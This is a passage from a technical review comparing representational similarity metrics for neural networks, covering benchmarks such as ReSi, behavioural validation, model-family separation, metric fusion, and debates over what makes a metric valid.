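ReSi extends this approach to 24 similarity measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, language and images. Two of its six tests check similarity scores against differences in the models' accuracy or predictions. The other four check them against differences that should exist between models or layers by design, for example because Klabunde and colleagues trained some models on random labels.

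The next table gives the results for BERT models that classify the sentiment of film reviews. The Jaccard measure, which is closely related to k-NN overlap, divides the number of neighbours two networks share by the number of distinct inputs in the two neighbourhoods combined.

| Test | What should score as more similar | Linear CKA | Procrustes | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | models with closer accuracy | −0.06 | −0.14 | 0.17 |
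| Outputs | models with closer output probabilities | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Random labels | models trained with the same share of random labels | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Shortcuts | models whose training data contained an equally reliable artificial clue | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Augmentation | models trained with the same amount of altered data | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Layers | layers that are closer together | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

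The accuracy, output and layer tests use rank correlations. The other three use the area under a precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every pair of models from the same group scores higher than every pair from different groups. Its chance level is the share of pairs from the same group, which is 0.17 for five groups of five models.

CKA was better than Jaccard at detecting random labels and augmentation in BERT, while Jaccard was better at detecting shortcuts. Almost every measure did poorly on the accuracy test, perhaps because its models differed only in their random seeds. One of the graph datasets has 1,000 test inputs, so a measured accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Much of the difference in accuracy between two seeds may therefore be noise.

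The measures also ranked differently across domains. These are their positions among the 24 measures, ordered by median rank over all tests.

| Measure | Graphs | Language | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 11 | 1 | 8 |
| Jaccard | 7 | 12 | 1 |
| RSA | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| Procrustes | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| SVCCA | 19 | 8 | 22 |
| Distance correlation | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Klabunde and colleagues conclude that no measure consistently performs best. Distance correlation came closest. It resembles linear CKA but uses distances, whereas CKA in effect uses squared distances, so distant pairs have less influence on it. Its results still varied between tests, and it scored only 0.39 on the BERT shortcut test.

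A small change in preprocessing could matter as much as the choice of metric. ReSi includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first scale both activation matrices to the same norm. On the BERT models trained with random labels, Procrustes distance scored 0.86 without scaling and 0.49 with it. For one type of graph network, its correlation with differences in outputs was −0.18 without scaling and 0.63 with it. Following HRSA's rule that a geometry metric must ignore isotropic scaling would therefore have given a worse result on the BERT test and a better one on the graph network test.

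The accuracy and output tests concern function. The random-label and augmentation tests concern training history, which need not correspond to any one of the three levels. The layer test concerns depth, and the shortcut test concerns which information a network uses. None of the six tests checks whether individual units match. The benchmark mostly examines the last hidden layer of classifiers, and Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully control what a model learns. Two models trained in the same way may still have learned different solutions, and the benchmark would then penalize a metric for correctly separating them.

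### Metrics that agree with behaviour

Bo and colleagues argue that a metric should distinguish models that behave differently. They compared eight metrics on 19 vision models and 20 sets of images, including stylised pictures, silhouettes, faces and flowers. For each model and image set, they trained a linear readout on activations, mainly from the layer before the output. They then compared the readouts' answers using several behavioural measures, such as whether two models made errors on the same images.

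The behavioural measures largely agreed about which models were alike, with an average correlation of 0.85. The representational metrics agreed less, with an average correlation of 0.58. Procrustes similarity agreed best with behaviour, with a correlation of 0.70, followed by linear CKA at 0.66, RSA at 0.53, linear regression from one network's units to the other's at 0.30, and CCA at 0.22.

These results concern what a new linear readout can decode, so they may not hold for the networks' own outputs. They also favour CKA to some extent by design, because Harvey and colleagues showed that CKA is an average agreement between linear readouts. CKA and CCA imply different penalties on those readouts, which may partly explain the gap between the two metrics.

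Untrained models may also have raised the correlations. Bo and colleagues included untrained versions of AlexNet, ResNet and two transformers. Procrustes similarity separated trained from untrained models with a d′ of 3.73, compared with 0.57 for CCA and 0.55 for linear regression. Suppose that 4 of 19 models are untrained, and that pairs of trained models score three standard deviations higher than all other pairs on both a representational metric and a behavioural one. The two measures would then have a correlation of 0.68 even if they were otherwise unrelated. Repeating the comparison with only trained models would show how well the metrics track subtler differences in behaviour.

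The metrics ranked differently when judged by how well they separated architectures. Soft matching separated convolutional networks from transformers best, with a d′ of 1.61, while the behavioural measures hardly separated them, reaching at most 0.61. A researcher who chooses a metric because it distinguishes architectures would therefore be choosing it for differences that had little to do with behaviour in these tests.

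### Separating families of models

In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu and colleagues used family membership as the ground truth. They grouped 35 vision models into six families by architecture and by whether training used labels. They calculated two measures of separation besides the d′ values reported earlier.

| Metric | d′ | Silhouette | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
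| Procrustes | 3.03 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Linear regression | 2.02 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen pair of models from the same family scores higher than a randomly chosen pair from different families. The silhouette is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is a model's average distance to its own family and b is its average distance to another family.

Wu and colleagues conclude that metrics separate model families less well as they allow more flexible mappings, from matching units to rotating them to mixing them freely. The evidence is clear for linear regression, which separated families worst on all three measures. It is weaker for soft matching and Procrustes analysis, whose AUCs differ by only 0.0015. Their silhouettes differ more, but a silhouette also falls when a metric adds the same amount to every distance. For example, distances of 0.2 within a family and 0.4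 between families give a silhouette of 0.5. Adding 0.4 to both reduces it to 0.25, although the families are just as distinct.

A metric's flexibility cannot fully explain how well it separates model families. On the same 35 models, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-Driven Typology of Vision Models from Integrated Representational Metrics*, obtained a d′ of 3.91 with linear CKA and 2.96 with Procrustes alignment. Both methods ignore rotations, so at least part of the gap must come from something else, such as the greater weight CKA gives to directions with high variance. PWCCA and SVCCA scored only 1.55 and 1.02. These results suggest that the families differ more in their geometry than in what a linear readout can recover, though Wu and colleagues leave open whether the weak separation reflects shared solutions or the limits of the metrics.

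### Combining several metrics

*A Data-Driven Typology* also combines seven metrics, using a method that biologists developed to merge different kinds of molecular data. The method, similarity network fusion, has four steps:

1. For each metric, convert the similarities between models into a network in which similar models have strong links.
2. For each model, make a second version of the network that keeps only the links to its five nearest neighbours.
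3. Repeatedly replace each metric's full network with the average of the other metrics' networks, smoothed along its own nearest-neighbour links.
4. Average the resulting networks.

Fusing the metrics strengthens links that several of them support and tends to remove weak links that appear in only one. The fused network had a d′ of 11.84, three times that of the best single metric. It also did better than a simple average of the seven scores.

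This increase may exaggerate how much information the metrics add to one another. In the third step, each new link between two models is a weighted average of about 25 old ones, one for each combination of their neighbours. If the neighbours were all in the right families and the noise in the links were independent, the averaging could reduce that noise fivefold. This would raise a d′ of 3.95 to about 20, even with only one metric. Applying the same smoothing to RSA on its own would show how much of the improvement comes from combining metrics. Brain data provide some separate support for combining them, since the fused network matched the same visual areas across different people better than any single metric did.

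The fused network also unexpectedly placed most models trained without labels in one cluster, so some ResNets were closer to vision transformers trained without labels than to ResNets trained with labels. Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images, instead clustered with ConvNeXt and Swin, two architectures that mix ideas from convolutional networks and transformers. Among models trained without labels, the evaluation had counted convolutional networks and transformers as separate families, so grouping them together partly contradicts the ground truth used to validate the clustering.

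Wu and colleagues recommend the fused network for finding broad groups of models and the individual metrics for more detailed questions. Combining metrics from different levels makes the result harder to interpret, because a strong link may reflect similar units, similar geometry or similar readouts. The groups also depend on which metrics are combined. All the models were trained on ImageNet, so the groups may change with other training data.

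### When part of a representation differs from the whole

All these benchmarks evaluate scores that compare two representations. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) measures whether different units in one representation have the same geometry, which such scores cannot show. The method splits the units into two random halves, computes the cosine distance between every pair of inputs in each half, and correlates the two sets of distances by rank. The stability score is the average correlation over 30 random splits.

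This score depends on the axes. For example, the rectangle from an earlier section has corners at (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). With only two units, each half contains one, and cosine distance depends only on whether two activations have the same sign. The first unit separates the first two inputs from the last two, while the second separates the first and third from the others. The distances from the two units have a correlation of −0.5. After a 45-degree rotation, both units separate the first two inputs from the last two, so the correlation is 1. CKA between the original and rotated versions is 1, because the rotation does not change the geometry of the whole layer.

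Raju compared stability with CKA in 2,463 configurations of encoders for images, language, proteins and other data. The relationship depended on the comparison.

| Comparison | Configurations | Rank correlation of CKA and stability |
|---|---|---|
| Transformations without principal components | 1,278 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary pretrained encoders | 237 | 0.33 |
| Compression to principal components | 948 | −0.47 |

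Raju does not interpret a correlation over all the configurations, because it would depend on how many of each kind were in the sample. The negative value arises because keeping more principal components brings a representation closer to the original, which raises CKA, while two halves of the components tend to disagree because each component carries different information.

Stability matters for studies that examine only some of a network's units. DINOv2, an image model that performs well on new tasks, was in the least stable quarter of 170 vision models on five of six datasets. When Raju trained probes on random subsets of units, more stable representations tended to have more consistent probe accuracy on five of the six datasets, after accounting for how well each representation suited the task. So even when two models have a high CKA, results from a subset of units may not hold for the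 rest.

### Where language models converge

The choice of inputs and layers can change a conclusion even when the metric stays the same. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 800 problems in maths, science, common sense and common misconceptions. Most of their averages cover the 14 smaller models. They recorded the activations at the last token of each problem, before the models began to answer.

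The models appeared more alike on problems that most of them failed. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. Usama and Chang suggest that difficult problems spread a model's attention more evenly over the input, which would make different models process it similarly. They found that attention correlated with difficulty but did not test whether one causes the other.

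Maths problems showed the opposite pattern, with a CKA of 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. The differences in CKA (hard minus easy) for the four subjects were 0.110, 0.084, 0.007 and −0.122. Their average is 0.02, compared with 0.067 when all subjects are combined, so part of the overall difference may come from a different mix of subjects in the hard and easy sets.

The study's CKA formula does not correct for small samples, and the two sets contained only 201 and 224 problems. For a participation ratio of 50, the chance score would be about 0.25 in the hard set. If hard problems produced activations that filled more directions, their CKA would rise for that reason alone. Nearest-neighbour overlap does not have this problem, and it was also higher for hard problems, at 0.645 compared with 0.584. SVCCA was higher for hard problems as well. The overall direction of the result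 was therefore the same under all three metrics, although it varied by subject.

Usama and Chang also divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the answer would be correct. CKA averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They interpret this to mean that the models encode problems similarly but produce answers differently. Both values come from the same token, so the contrast is between early and late layers, not between successive steps of written reasoning. The paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 unless the two averages cover very different layers.

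CKA averaged 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. A high score between language models may therefore be due in large part to their shared architecture, so an untrained baseline is useful alongside the permutation baseline, which corrects for chance but not for architecture.

The evidence about function is less clear. A probe trained to predict one model's correct answers was 66% accurate on another model, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been 62.9% accurate. Usama and Chang do not explain how they transferred probes between models of different widths. Removing the directions that the probe used changed 1.5% of answers in one test and 5.5% in a larger one. They conclude that the models share information about correctness but hardly use it, though the transferred probe's small advantage over the 62.9% baseline is weak evidence that the models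 share this information.

### What makes a metric valid

Usama and Chang treat high CKA on failed problems as evidence that similar representations do not imply similar reasoning. Someone who judges metrics by behaviour could treat the same result as evidence against CKA. Choosing between these interpretations requires a prior view of what the metric should measure.

Judging metrics by how well they group models into known families has an advantage, since the labels are available before anyone looks at the activations. But it assumes that models built in the same way have similar representations, which is often what a comparison is meant to test. If models from different families have converged on similar representations, a metric that correctly detects this will score lower.

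Bo and colleagues defend behaviour as the criterion because neuroscientists often use similarity between a model and a brain to infer what the brain area does. That inference is unsafe if the metric can be high when the functions differ. They cite Cloos and colleagues, who constructed artificial data that scored highly against brain recordings under linear regression and CKA but did not encode the variables needed for the task.

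Behaviour is an incomplete standard for judging metrics. Bo and colleagues note that a different readout, such as one that uses only a few neurons, could change their ranking of metrics and make individual units more important. They also accept that networks can produce the same behaviour in different ways, so a good metric need not reproduce the behavioural results exactly. If it did, researchers could compare behaviour alone.

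A third approach is to choose the metric to suit a stated question. Klabunde and colleagues favour this because models can differ in accuracy, robustness, training data or the features they use, and no single ground truth covers all of these. But researchers could try several metrics first and then state the question that suits the most striking result. *A Data-Driven Typology* warns that relying on one metric makes such cherry-picking easy. Stating the question and the metric before seeing the scores would reduce this risk.

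Many researchers cite RSA results as evidence that image networks explain human vision mechanistically, by describing the parts and activities responsible for it. But RSA can use either correlation distance or Euclidean distance. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, Grujičić argues that these distances pick out different types of mechanism in the network and the brain, and that nothing establishes which type is relevant to recognising objects.

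The response patterns (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) have a correlation distance of 0 but a Euclidean distance of 3.7. Correlation distance treats them as the same, which would be appropriate if only the relative activity of neurons mattered, but a mistake if the brain also used the overall strength of the response to identify objects. A high RSA score is not enough to determine which is true.

Grujičić concludes that RSA does not show that these networks describe the mechanism the brain uses. Grujičić attributes the problem partly to the models, because researchers build them with little theory about vision, which leaves too many solutions possible. Grujičić proposes putting more theory into the models and choosing similarity measures relevant to object recognition. The behavioural tests of Bo and colleagues offer one way to choose such measures, but only if one accepts their assumption about how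 the brain reads out its own activity.

Even a precise question may require different metrics for different kinds of network. For predicting differences in outputs, Klabunde and colleagues recommend Jaccard similarity for vision models, distance correlation for language models and RSA for graph networks.
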